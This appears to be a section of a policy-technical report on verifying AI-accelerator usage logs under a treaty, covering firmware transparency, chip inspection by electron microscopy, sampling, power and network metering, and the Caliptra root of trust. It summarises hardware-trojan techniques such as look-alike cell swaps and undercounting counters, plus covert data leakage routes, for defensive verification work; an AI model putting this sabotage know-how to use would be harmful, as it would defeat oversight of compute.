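In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, which use Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data if compromised must have its software attested by at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the hardware. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), outsiders can inspect the open-source software that Google and Apple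 built for the machines. A treaty could also require two independent roots of trust, preferably from vendors in rival countries. Apple's signing rule would not work for a treaty because Apple alone approves the software.

Google logs a name and a hash for each factory version of the software on its Pixel phones, starting with the Pixel 6. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* explains that signing and logging are separate processes, so a thief who signed a malicious version with Google's key would still have to get it into the log. However, the phone's owner has to look up the version in the log, and a listing shows only that Google released the software. The owner relies on Google's own audits for assurance that the code is harmless.

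Google's *Firmware Transparency demo design* comes closer to what a usage logger needs, because the device itself checks that its firmware has been recorded in a log. An insider who secretly changed the source before a build would have to log the resulting firmware, or devices would reject it. If the builds are reproducible, software can then detect the change automatically; otherwise, people must search the binary by hand. The demonstration performs the device's check in a bootloader, though Google would expect a real product to do so in read-only memory. The design leaves open who could expel a misbehaving log operator, which a treaty would have to settle.

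ArmoredWitness does most of this. Each log entry identifies the source, compiler and settings used to build a binary, and a public tool rebuilds the binary for every new entry to check that it matches the logged one. The device stores proof that its firmware is in the log and checks that proof each time it starts. Its makers acknowledge that they could have installed secret firmware that skips these checks, so they supply a tool that lets the device's keeper extract the firmware and compare it with the log.

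A public log of firmware updates could be useful even for chips that can't check it themselves. Glasklar Teknik's *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* proposes a device that signs something only after receiving proof that it is in a public log. If the update key existed only inside such devices, every update that secure boot accepted would be in the log.

### Time to review an update

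A public list is more useful if outsiders can study a binary before any chip runs it. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner, so its servers may run code that no outsider has examined yet. A treaty could require each version to be published at least, say, 30 days before any chip runs it. If the witnesses dated the roots they signed, the chip could enforce the wait by requiring two signed roots, dated at least 30 days apart, that both include the new version.

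Waiting is dangerous when the update fixes a flaw. A host could compare the old and new binaries, find the flaw with the help of an AI model, and exploit it for the rest of the month. The parties could shorten the wait to two days for updates that carry four signatures instead of three. In that time, each government could rebuild a small logger, rerun its proofs and read the changed lines, though a large program would be hard to review so quickly.

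### The withdrawal of HAWK

The parties could avoid all these arrangements by making the firmware permanent, but then they could never repair it, and a permanent choice can go wrong quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for quantum-resistant signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing charges, and the researcher who guided it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

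| Version | Estimated cost of finding a key before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a test version) | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The Hacker News (2026) reports these estimates and says Anthropic's program should break a HAWK-256 key in under four hours on a 96-core server. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on July 29. Doubling HAWK's parameters would have restored its strength but made it uncompetitive.

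No product used HAWK, and the two larger versions are still impractical to break. But if a vendor had built HAWK-512 into its chips' read-only memory as the only way to check updates, the computation needed to attack it would have fallen by a factor of about 4 trillion, and the vendor could not have switched to larger keys or a different scheme. If a later discovery made forgery practical, the 3-of-5 rule would fail as well, because an attacker who could break one party's key could break three.

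Petrie and Aarne describe a related problem with a permanent fallback version, which would assure hosts that no future update could impose harsher limits. If the fallback had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the users' cooperation.

Some code has to be permanent, since something must check the first update. A hash-based signature scheme seems the best choice for that check. Measured boot already depends on a secure hash function, so the scheme requires little additional trust, and its limit on the number of signatures hardly matters for firmware that changes a few times a year. The parties can keep everything else replaceable, including the scheme that signs the log. If that scheme weakens, an update can make the logger sign its latest entry with a new scheme. Because the log is a hash chain, the new signature also protects all the earlier entries, as long as the update arrives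 before anyone can forge the old signatures.

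## Checking the silicon and measuring from outside the chip

The firmware can only report the number it reads from the usage counter. If the counter advances once for every two operations, the approved logger will sign and send half the true usage, even though every proof about its code still holds. The fault might be in the counter's published design, or the factory might have built a different circuit. A sound counter can also be badly connected. If half the wires from the accelerator's arithmetic units end before they reach the counter, it will count only the signals that arrive.

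The rule for gaps in the log also depends on the hardware, because inspectors count missing time as work at the chip's top speed, which they normally learn from the vendor. A vendor that stated half the real speed would halve the work counted for every power cut. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones. For a more exact figure, inspectors could use images of the circuits to work out how many operations the chip performs per clock cycle, then measure the clock speed through the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

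### From design code to silicon

Engineers describe a digital circuit in register-transfer-level code (RTL), the hardware equivalent of source code. A line for the usage counter might be

`if (op_done) count <= count + 1;`

A synthesis tool turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Most of the gates are standard cells, ready-made designs from the factory's library. Another tool positions each cell and draws the wires. The result is a layout, a file of the shapes in every layer of the chip. The factory makes stencils from the layout and uses them to print the layers on silicon.

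| Comparison | Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| RTL with the specification | Review and formal proof | The vendor must disclose the RTL |
| Netlist with the RTL | Software proves that both compute the same function | Inspectors must trust or check that software |
| Layout with the netlist | Software identifies the gates and wires from their shapes | The layout contains the factory's trade secrets |
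| Chip with the layout | Microscope images | The examination destroys the chip |

Proving equivalence lets inspectors accept any layout that computes the right function, without repeating the vendor's whole process as they do when they rebuild firmware. Baker and colleagues warn of two problems with repeating it: design tools may give a different layout on each run, and a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

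They can also recover the circuit's logic from the chip itself. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces the methods for doing this, from early manual work to graph theory and machine learning. A usage counter is small enough for engineers to compare the recovered circuit with the RTL by hand. Its input wires are harder to check because they start in the proprietary part of the accelerator. The vendor would have to disclose the layout along those wires and at their starting points.

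### Photographing the gates

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well inspectors can compare a chip with its layout. They had four chips from the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer generations of manufacturing (lower numbers mean smaller features). They couldn't alter finished chips, so one group changed the design files to make each chip appear to contain four extra cells and six replaced ones. The other group had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

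The searchers milled each chip open from behind, dissolved the remaining silicon with a chemical, and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Their software aligned thousands of images with the layout and compared each cell with others of the same type. It found 37 of the 40 changes, missing three replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, or about one in 6,600, some of them caused by dirt. On the 28-nanometer chip, one speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

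Imaging one or two square millimeters of each chip took between 23 and 53 hours. An H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so at the speed achieved on the 28-nanometer chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to cover it. Inspectors would therefore image only the logger, the counter and their surroundings.

The images also show only the gates, and a saboteur could leave every gate in place and reroute a wire above them. To see the wiring, inspectors have to remove and photograph the upper layers one at a time, and a modern chip can have up to 100. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by grinding separate copies of the chip down to different layers and scanning them in parallel.

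The same equipment can read the start-up code, which measured boot can't check. One common type of read-only memory stores each bit as the presence or absence of a tiny connection. Inspectors can photograph these connections, use software to convert the images to bytes, and compare the result with the binary they built from source. A 64-kilobyte memory holds 524,288 bits, so if the software misread one bit in 10,000, about 52 bits would differ from that binary even if nobody had changed the memory. Inspectors could look at those places again under higher magnification to tell misread bits from changed ones. Some memories store bits through doping, the addition of small amounts of other elements to the silicon, which ordinary images don't show. A treaty could exclude that type.

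### Gates that look the same

The misses on the 28-nanometer chip could have come from poor images or from cells that really look alike. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images to find out which. They looked at each cell's vias, the vertical metal plugs that connect the chip's layers and appear as bright dots. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 images to remove noise, then scored each pair of types by the share of vias that matched, with 1 meaning identical patterns.

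| Process | Replaced cells found by Puschner and colleagues | False alarms | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms | Pairs scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 5 |

The new method found all the planted replacements, including the three that the first team had missed, so better software helps. But the first team had chosen its replacements at random. A saboteur would choose from the pairs in the last column, which have different functions but the same pattern of vias. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the 1 on unchanged.

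Dorschel and colleagues showed what such a swap could do to Ibex, OpenTitan's processor core. By exchanging two cells in a 28-nanometer layout, or three in a 65-nanometer one, they made the processor's check of a program's privileges always succeed. They tested the altered layouts in simulation and did not manufacture them. On a logger with this flaw, any other program on the processor could overwrite the usage reading. Ordinary testing would expose this version as soon as a program without privileges tried an operation that requires them. A version that waited for a trigger would be harder to catch, but it would require swapping many more cells.

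Designers can defend against this by not using cells that have a double. Excluding nine cell types from the 28-nanometer design increased its area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by only 0.022 percent. The factory could still insert an excluded cell, but that cell would no longer resemble the one it replaced. This defense works against swaps within the factory's library, the only attack that Dorschel and colleagues considered. A factory could also alter a transistor's behavior by changing its doping, without moving a via. Special microscope techniques can reveal doping, but they are expensive to apply to a whole chip.

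Dorschel and colleagues expect more look-alike cells in newer processes, and AI accelerators use some of the newest. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 designers tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometer process against three specialists in hardware sabotage, but even highly optimized layouts kept some weaknesses that the specialists could exploit. The difficulty of inspecting and protecting newer chips is another reason to put the logger on a separate processor, which can use an older 90- or 40-nanometer process. The usage counter, however, has to stay in the accelerator, where inspection is hardest.

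### How many chips to destroy

Inspectors can't destroy every chip, so they choose some at random, as nuclear inspectors do with their devices. If a share p of the chips is altered and inspectors examine k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01 and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The result is almost the same whether the host owns 50,000 chips or a million. Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000, so destroying 300 would cost about $9 million. For a site with 100,000 such chips, that is 0.3 percent of the purchase price.

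One percent is a sensible target for a site of that size. It amounts to 1,000 altered accelerators, which at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could secretly pass the European threshold in about 290 days. To find a substitution of 0.1 percent with the same confidence, inspectors would have to destroy about 3,000 chips, at a cost of $90 million. But 100 altered accelerators would need eight years to reach the threshold, so the extra expense would bring little benefit.

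The formula assumes that inspectors recognize an altered chip when they examine it. If they missed half of the altered chips at random, examining 300 chips would give them only a 78 percent chance of detecting one. But a saboteur would probably make the same change to every altered chip, and inspectors who miss that change under the microscope once will usually miss it every time. Inspectors must also choose which chips to examine after the chips are installed, and watch each one until it reaches the laboratory. Otherwise the host could swap an altered chip for an unaltered one on the way.

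Sampling doesn't help when every chip shares a design flaw. Suppose the vendor's layout contains a gate, absent from the RTL, that blocks the counter's input after a certain pattern passes through the accelerator. All 300 chips will match the layout. Puschner et al. and Dorschel et al. both assume that the designer is honest and that tampering is a risk only after the designer hands over the layout. Under a treaty, the vendor may be helping the host, so inspectors also have to compare the layout with the RTL and prove that the RTL counts every operation. These checks will still miss a fault that stops the arithmetic units from signaling some of their operations, unless the vendor also discloses the part of those units that produces the signal.

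*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks at every stage from design through manufacturing. Cankaya and colleagues list some of these attacks: malicious circuits bought from other companies, altered doping, and a different piece of silicon inside a normal-looking package. No update can repair these once the chip is in use. Because no single technique protects against every attack, Ilhan and colleagues recommend overlapping checks, with the most thorough for products where an attack would do the most damage.

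For a usage log, that means focusing on the counter, its wires, the start-up memory and the private-key storage. Infrared photography doesn't destroy the chip, so inspectors might use it on many chips to look for swapped silicon. Its resolution is too low to identify individual gates, however. Ilhan and colleagues also propose that neutral authorities carry out the checks, but rival governments may find it simpler to let each side pick and examine its own samples.

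### Depending less on any one maker

Imaging leaves enough doubt to justify designing the logger so that one dishonest chipmaker can't corrupt it. One way is to use an FPGA, a chip with thousands of identical logic blocks that its owner programs after manufacture. The maker can't know in advance which blocks will form the logger, and inspectors can choose a new arrangement after delivery. This makes it hard to build in a fault that affects only the usage reading.

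An FPGA's maker could still sabotage the parts that every design uses, such as the circuit that loads the configuration. The configuration needs the same controls as firmware, since anyone who can replace it can replace the logger. FPGAs are slower than custom chips and use more power, but a logger can tolerate both. But an FPGA can't replace the usage counter, because the counter has to sit beside the accelerator's arithmetic units.

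Another way is to run the logger on processors from rival suppliers and compare their results. Baker and colleagues note that this can detect backdoors that their makers have not coordinated. Suppose a Chinese processor and an American one both read the counter and form entry 413. If the entries differ by even one bit, the host withholds them and calls the inspector. A false entry gets through only if both processors contain the same fault. The comparison also protects the host, because neither processor can hide a message in the entry unless the other writes the same message.

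With a third processor, the log could continue after one failed, because the other two could outvote it. A majority vote would be risky if two of the three suppliers answered to the same government, so the rules should require the Chinese and American processors to agree on every entry, with spares from each country. The hardware would be cheap compared with a $30,000 accelerator. However, all the processors read the same counter, so if it undercounts, they will all agree on the wrong number.

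Voting doesn't protect a private key either. If each processor holds a copy, one dishonest maker can steal it. Microscope images can't show whether somebody at the factory recorded a key. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, an outline by the blockchain research company Flashbots of how to verify chips, starts with the problem of whether inspection can establish trust in embedded keys.

Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, avoided the problem by never putting the whole key in one chip. Their device, Myst, contains 120 smart-card chips, and they designed it on the assumption that some are malicious and that nobody can tell which. To make a key, each chip in a group picks a secret number and publishes a value calculated from it. The following example uses three chips and the small numbers from the earlier signature example (p = 23, q = 11, g = 4).

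| Chip | Secret share | Published value, 4 to the power of the share, mod 23 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 18 |
| B | 5 | 12 |
| C | 6 | 2 |
| Whole key | 14 mod 11 = 3 | 18 × 12 × 2 mod 23 = 18 |

The product of the published values is the public key. The corresponding private key is 3, since 4³ leaves 18 when divided by 23, but no chip ever calculates this key. To sign, each chip uses its own share to produce part of the signature, and the parts are then combined. All the chips send one another hashes of their published values before any chip reveals its value. Otherwise the last chip could wait to see the others' values and choose one that cancelled them, leaving a public key whose private key it alone knew.

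If each maker independently has a probability e of being compromised, a group of k chips from different makers keeps the key safe with probability 1 − eᵏ. With e = 0.1 and three chips, that probability is 99.9 percent. The weak assumption is that the makers are independent. Mavroudis and colleagues say that if one company designed all the chips, Myst protects only against tampering during manufacture.

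Signing took about half a second, whether the group had one chip or ten. With its chips in 40 groups of three, the prototype produced 77 signatures a second, far more than a usage log needs. A group of five chips can also tolerate failures if any three are enough to sign, as in the rule for firmware updates. Without that tolerance, the host would have to accept charges for missing hours whenever a foreign-made chip did not sign.

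Myst protects the key, but it will still sign a false statement if an authorized computer submits one. To prevent this in a usage log, each chip would have to receive the counter reading directly and sign no other reading. Mavroudis and colleagues also assume that the software on the chips can be trusted, so all the earlier checks on source code and builds are still needed.

### Comparing the log with a power meter

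Measurements from outside the accelerator can expose a false counter because they don't rely on the counter. Electricity is the easiest to measure. The inspector and the host can each put a meter on the same cable and compare readings, so neither has to trust the other's equipment.

Suppose 1,000 accelerators each draw 700 watts for 30 days, using 504,000 kilowatt-hours in total. If test runs show that a chip drawing 700 watts performs at most 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the site can have done no more than 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations that month. Suppose the logs add up to only 5.2 × 10²³. Somebody may have halved the count, or the chips may have spent much of their power moving data instead of calculating.

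Inspectors can't tell from the meter which explanation is right. Baker and colleagues report that accelerators can run at anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of their theoretical speed, depending on the workload. Their power draw also depends on number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature. Training speed for Meta's Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. Chips often do more operations per unit of energy when running slowly than at full speed, so inspectors have to set the ceiling using the most efficient setting they can find.

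Meters are better for confirming that the log is complete. If a chip draws 700 watts through an hour that its log records as idle, it has been working. The same is true if it draws power during a supposed failure. One meter per server may be enough for this purpose. More precise estimates may need a sensor on every accelerator, which Baker and colleagues say could mean making and installing millions of devices. Petrie and Aarne mention an add-on prototype that measures power, so hosts would not have to wait for a new generation of chips.

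If the log also included memory traffic, inspectors could check a host's claim that the power was used to move data. A vendor could falsify both counters, but it would have to keep them consistent with the meter under every workload the inspectors tried.

### Recording what enters and leaves the data center

Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that records the network traffic between a data center and the outside world. The gateway hashes everything that passes through it, and the inspector receives only the hashes. The host keeps the data. When the inspector challenges a hash, the host sends the corresponding data to a protected facility, where computers rerun the computation and check whether the declared model produces the recorded answers.

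The sampling formula applies here too. If the host has misreported 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record, however much traffic there was. These checks use up no hardware, so the inspector can make far more of them than inspections that destroy a chip.

Neither side has to trust the other's processor in the gateway. The inspector supplies the processor that calculates the hashes, and the host supplies a second device that releases them on a fixed schedule, so the first cannot send messages by varying its timing. A glass splitter on each fiber sends part of the light to the other party. This lets the host recompute every hash and confirm that nothing else went to the inspector, while the inspector can confirm that the host's device passed the hashes on unchanged. Optical isolators keep either side from interfering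 with the other's copy. Both sides have to trust only the physics of splitting light, which is much easier to check than a processor.

This sets a minimum for the logged total, while the power meter sets a maximum. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of one. If the same 1,000 accelerators sent out 4 × 10¹² tokens from this model during the month, they must have done at least 8 × 10²³ operations, unless they reused stored answers, so the logged total of 5.2 × 10²³ would be false. The host could claim that a smaller model wrote the answers, but that model would not reproduce them at the inspector's facility.

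Nobody has yet tested the complete design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, with parts costing less than the engineers' time. A busy 100-gigabit link carries about a petabyte a day, which the host would have to store for as long as the treaty required. The researchers estimate that this storage would add very little to the cost of a modern data center.

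The gateway has two large gaps. The first is that the same model can give slightly different answers on repeated runs. Inspectors have to tolerate these small differences, and the host can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would escape this way. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, would then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, and DeepSeek has released such software for one of its leading models.

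The second gap is work that sends no data out of the data center. A host could secretly train a model for months without producing any traffic at the gateway for inspectors to check, although the chips would still draw power. Taps on the links inside the data center could record the training, but Baker and colleagues calculate that each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors could keep only a random sample. The gateway also has to be the only way out, so inspectors would need to search the building for hidden cables and radio transmitters. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to others.

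## What chip companies have published so far

Outside measurements can expose a false log, but most checks on the logging firmware require material that only the vendor has, such as source code, circuit designs and exact build instructions. No chip company has published a usage logger that a rival government could audit. Several have published other security firmware, and the most complete release, Caliptra, contains much of the supporting parts that a logger would need.

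### Caliptra and its founders

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that a chip company builds into its own processor. It is among the first parts of the chip to start. It holds the chip's identity keys, stores measurements of the other firmware and signs attestations. Microsoft, Google and AMD announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-center hardware, and Nvidia joined soon after. According to SemiAnalysis's *Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips*, Microsoft and Google had each wanted a different root of trust in the chips they bought, and AMD brought them together on one design.

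An engineer on the project told SemiAnalysis that the block occupies well under one square millimeter on a 7-nanometer chip, or about a thousandth of an H100's area. That is small enough for inspectors to photograph in full.

The CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware organization, hosts the Caliptra project. Anyone can contribute code, attend the meetings or build the design into a chip. But according to CHIPS Alliance slides from 2025, a committee of the four founding companies, all American, decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, so any three can settle a dispute. The committee also controls the Caliptra trademark. A Chinese chipmaker could use the code without asking these companies, but it would have no vote on the next version.

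### What outsiders can read and run

The public material covers the specification, the hardware design code (RTL), the start-up code, and the firmware that runs after it. CHIPS Alliance releases the code under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone copy and change it. CHIPS Alliance's *Additional Resources* describes the tests and explains how to build and test the firmware. The project also supplies software emulators, so a government's engineers can run the start-up code and attack it on their own computers before they buy a chip.

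Caliptra has grown quickly. Version 1.0 appeared in February 2024, 1.1 that September, 2.0 in April 2025 and 2.1 in the autumn of 2025. In the SemiAnalysis article, the Microsoft engineer Bryan Kelly warned that good security technology tends to accumulate features until they weaken it, and said "We want to keep Caliptra very clean and lean". Since then the project has added quantum-resistant cryptography and a second processor, and version 2.1 also manages encryption keys for storage drives (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). Each addition has a commercial use, but a usage logger doesn't need to manage keys for drives, and inspectors would have to review that code or show that it can't affect the log. They might do better to choose one version with few features and keep it for years.

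It is harder to establish which chips contain Caliptra. In 2022, Google and Microsoft planned to put it in their own chips in 2024, with AMD following soon after. ABI Research says Caliptra is in use in cloud infrastructure. But the companies have said more about their plans than about particular products, and an inspector would need a list of the models that contain Caliptra and the version in each.

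### Rebuilding the official binaries

Outsiders can try to reproduce Caliptra's binaries because the project identifies the source code for each one. *Add release history tables and ci-tools/release/release_info.py* (swenson, 2026), which the project adopted that April, lists the version number, exact source revision and hashes for every official release of the start-up code and firmware.

The firmware hashes cover only the programs, not the signed package around them, so a rebuilder doesn't need the vendor's signing key to reproduce them. The start-up code contains an identifier for its source revision, so rebuilders have to start from the project's version history rather than a loose copy of the files.

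The script that fills in the tables mostly downloads the official binaries and takes their hashes. It compiles the source only when a release has no ready-made binary, as with version 1.0.3 of the start-up code. The tables therefore record what the project released but do not prove that it came from the stated source. To check that, someone else has to compile each revision and compare the hashes. The project does not appear to make independent rebuilding a condition of release, although Debian now does.

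A government that got a match would also have a reference copy of the permanent start-up code to compare with the memory of sampled chips. But the parties would first have to agree on a trusted build of the Rust compiler.

### Two signatures on every update

Caliptra's firmware comes in a package with the public keys and signatures needed to check it. According to CHIPS Alliance documentation, the start-up code hashes the vendor's public keys and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses, tiny links that can be programmed only once. If the hashes differ, the boot fails. The vendor has an elliptic-curve key and a quantum-resistant key, which can use a hash-based scheme called LMS. A treaty could require LMS for this permanent check.

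The owner's signature gives less protection unless the chip has fuses for the owner's key and reports their contents to Caliptra. A chip that does both will refuse firmware that the registered owner hasn't signed, but the CHIPS Alliance specification makes the fuses optional. Without this setup, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware package, so anyone with vendor-signed firmware can add their own key and signature. The attestation will show which key they used, but the firmware will already be running.

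If the vendor and the host are on the same side, the parties could instead give the owner's key to the inspectors or split it among several governments, as Myst splits a key among chips.

Rollback protection depends on a security version number, which the developers raise when they fix a serious flaw. That number is zero for every firmware line from 1.0 to 2.0 in the project's list of compatible versions, so a chip that relied on it would accept any of them.

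### Keys that depend on the firmware

Caliptra derives its keys in roughly the way that a logger needs, so that altered firmware can't sign as the approved version. Let k₀ be a secret unique to the chip, F the first updatable stage and R the firmware that runs after it. Let d be the chip's debug setting and o the hash of the owner's key. With a keyed hash function M, the derivation is in outline

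k₁ = M(k₀, H(F), d, o)

k₂ = M(k₁, H(R))

The chip turns k₁ and k₂ into signing keys and issues a certificate for each. Changing one byte of R changes k₂. Changing F or switching on debugging changes k₁ and therefore k₂. An inspector who has recorded the approved firmware's public key will notice any of these changes.

The weak point is k₀, because the factory could keep a copy of the secret used to derive it. To guard against this, CHIPS Alliance provides two 16-byte slots that the owner can fill after delivery. The new values help determine k₀, so someone with only the factory's secret can no longer calculate the chip's keys. The procedure assumes that the owner is honest, but a host working with the vendor would know both the factory secret and the added values. In principle, the host could fill one slot and the inspector the other, without either learning the other's value. The inspector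 would still have to trust the chip maker's fuses to keep that value secret.

Version 2 also creates a problem for the host, because the chip signs its certificates with both an elliptic-curve scheme and ML-DSA-87, whose signatures can each carry up to 4,448 bytes of hidden data. Caliptra generates four of the certificates in its chain, so a dishonest chip could hide nearly 18 kilobytes in one set. The host could reduce the leak by handing over each certificate only once and having the inspector keep it.

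### NCC Group's review

In 2023 Microsoft paid NCC Group to review version 0.9 of Caliptra (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2023), before its first full release. The review followed the rules of OCP SAFE, an Open Compute Project program in which approved laboratories review the firmware of data-center devices and publish a short report. NCC Group is one of these laboratories and had helped design the program. That is normal in a young industry, but a rival government would see an American customer, an American-led design and a laboratory working under rules it helped write. The rival government could accept the rules and appoint its own laboratory.

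*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes the work in detail. Two consultants spent 30 person-days between August 16 and September 14 examining the start-up code and the two later stages of firmware. The RTL was outside the scope, although they consulted it and briefly checked the circuits for elliptic-curve signatures.

| Severity | Findings | Example |
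|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | |
| High | 2 | The chip could check one firmware image and run another |
| Medium | 5 | Response times could expose identifiers that protect stored measurements |
| Low | 6 | A buffer overflow in the code that records measurements |
| Informational | 13 | Outdated libraries in the build and test tools |

By October 13 the developers had fixed 25 of the 26 findings and accepted the risk of one informational item. NCC Group checked the fixes and found one of the medium flaws while doing so.

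One high-severity flaw would have let a host defeat secure boot. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip, and whichever side was using the circuit was supposed to lock it. But Caliptra's check for the lock left a brief opening, and Caliptra could read the circuit's result even while the other side held the lock. Malicious code elsewhere on the chip could use that opening to have the circuit hash a clean image while Caliptra loaded a different one. Caliptra would then read the clean image's hash, accept the signature and start the malicious firmware. On a chip with a usage logger, that firmware could halve every reading.

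The other high-severity flaw could lead an inspector to reject an untampered chip's answer as a forgery. Caliptra keeps measurements in a tree and derives a signing key from each branch. Adding a branch could change a neighboring branch's key, so the chip might supply a certificate for one key and then sign the inspector's random number with another.

Some questions the review left open matter as much as the flaws it found. The newest draft of the standard that governs this tree was available only to members of the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that wrote it, so the reviewers had to judge the code against an older revision. A treaty couldn't rely on an older revision, because a delegation couldn't tell whether a difference between it and the code was a fault. The firmware also contained hundreds of blocks marked "unsafe", in which Rust's compiler relaxes its checks on memory.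 The reviewers didn't have time to read them all, so they concentrated on those that outside data could reach. They found only one minor case of memory corruption and considered the use of Rust a strength.

Kisliakov and colleagues were less satisfied with the protection against voltage glitches and similar disturbances, which a host could attempt for months on its own chips. In one place, the source code seemed to wait for a random time and then check a status value again, but they found that the compiled instructions read the value before the wait began. The two reads were therefore a fixed number of cycles apart, and an attacker who could disturb one could disturb the other. The developers fixed this, but the reviewers still thought that software could only lower an attacker's success rate and recommended hardware defenses such as sensors.

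The review took thirty person-days, a modest effort for firmware that may end up in millions of chips, and much of the present code is newer than the review. According to CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slides, the RTL, start-up code and firmware have all been audited under SAFE. The project also plans audits of the software on the second processor. Treaty delegations would have to check which revision each audit covered.

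### What the chip maker adds

The published design is one block of a chip, and a chip company has to connect it to the rest. CHIPS Alliance expects companies to use the code unmodified, but it excludes from its scope the factory's own components, analog circuits, physical layout and testing after manufacture. It also excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package, which a host that owns the chips could attempt.

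CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* lists the signals that the surrounding chip must supply. Several of these signals could undermine a log even if Caliptra itself had no flaws.

| Supplied by the chip maker | What a dishonest chip maker could do |
|---|---|
| A 256-bit key that protects stored secrets | Keep a copy and use it to help recover the chip's identity key |
| The source of random bits | Supply bits it can predict, and so guess keys made from them |
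| The signal that debugging is off | Send "off" while a debugging port is open |
| Memory and clock circuits | Change stored data or disturb the processor at a chosen moment |

The 256-bit key has to stay secret, so the chip maker has a good reason not to publish the finished design in full. Inspectors could still examine the wires and circuits around the key without learning its value.

The chip maker would also have to connect Caliptra to the usage counter. Caliptra's firmware can read 64 general-purpose input wires, enough for the 64-bit counter in the earlier examples, but the standard firmware has no logging function. SemiAnalysis reports that Caliptra's founders do not allow proprietary versions of the firmware, so either the founders would have to add the logger to the common code or the parties to a treaty would have to maintain their own copy.

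A logger would be easier to put on the second processor, which version 2 introduced to run firmware specific to each chip. CHIPS Alliance provides a public kit for writing this firmware, including a small operating system called Tock that isolates programs from one another. But each chip company writes its own start-up code for this processor and may add its own drivers, including the one that would read the usage counter. The company doesn't have to publish the finished firmware, so a treaty would have to require it to publish whatever it added to the kit.

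### Signing measurements without judging them

Caliptra attests to the rest of a chip's firmware, but nobody in the project audits that firmware. In the original arrangement, the chip's own start-up code hashes the next program and passes the hash to Caliptra, which stores and later signs it. The signed hash identifies a company's firmware but doesn't show whether that firmware counts usage accurately.

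The hash may also be false. CHIPS Alliance's table of threats lists the risk that the chip will send Caliptra manipulated measurements, but leaves the countermeasure blank. Kisliakov and colleagues made a similar point about version 0.9. They concluded that measurement began in the part of the chip that loaded Caliptra's firmware, not in Caliptra, because Caliptra could not verify that part.

Version 2 narrows the gap because, in its fuller configuration, Caliptra itself checks and measures the second processor's main firmware before that firmware runs. But the processor's permanent start-up code still reports its own measurement.

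### OpenTitan and AMD

OpenTitan resembles Caliptra in openness but is a complete security chip. lowRISC, a British nonprofit company, coordinates the project, which may make OpenTitan slightly easier for a Chinese government to accept. The RTL is public, and so are the permanent start-up code and the stage that runs after it, as OpenTitan's *Device Software* describes. lowRISC also publishes nightly test results for the whole chip, including the groups of tests that do not all pass.

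In February 2025 Google announced that the Taiwanese company Nuvoton had begun making production OpenTitan chips. These chips contain analog circuits and memory with closed designs, so inspectors can't compare the whole chip with public code. OpenTitan could serve as a separate processor beside an accelerator, but it would still depend on the accelerator maker's usage counter.

In August 2023, AMD published source code for the firmware that isolates customers' virtual machines on its fourth-generation EPYC server processors, so that customers and researchers could inspect it. Google's engineers had previously reviewed such code under an arrangement with AMD. The release is for general-purpose processors, not AMD's AI accelerators, and covers one part of the firmware on the processor's security core.

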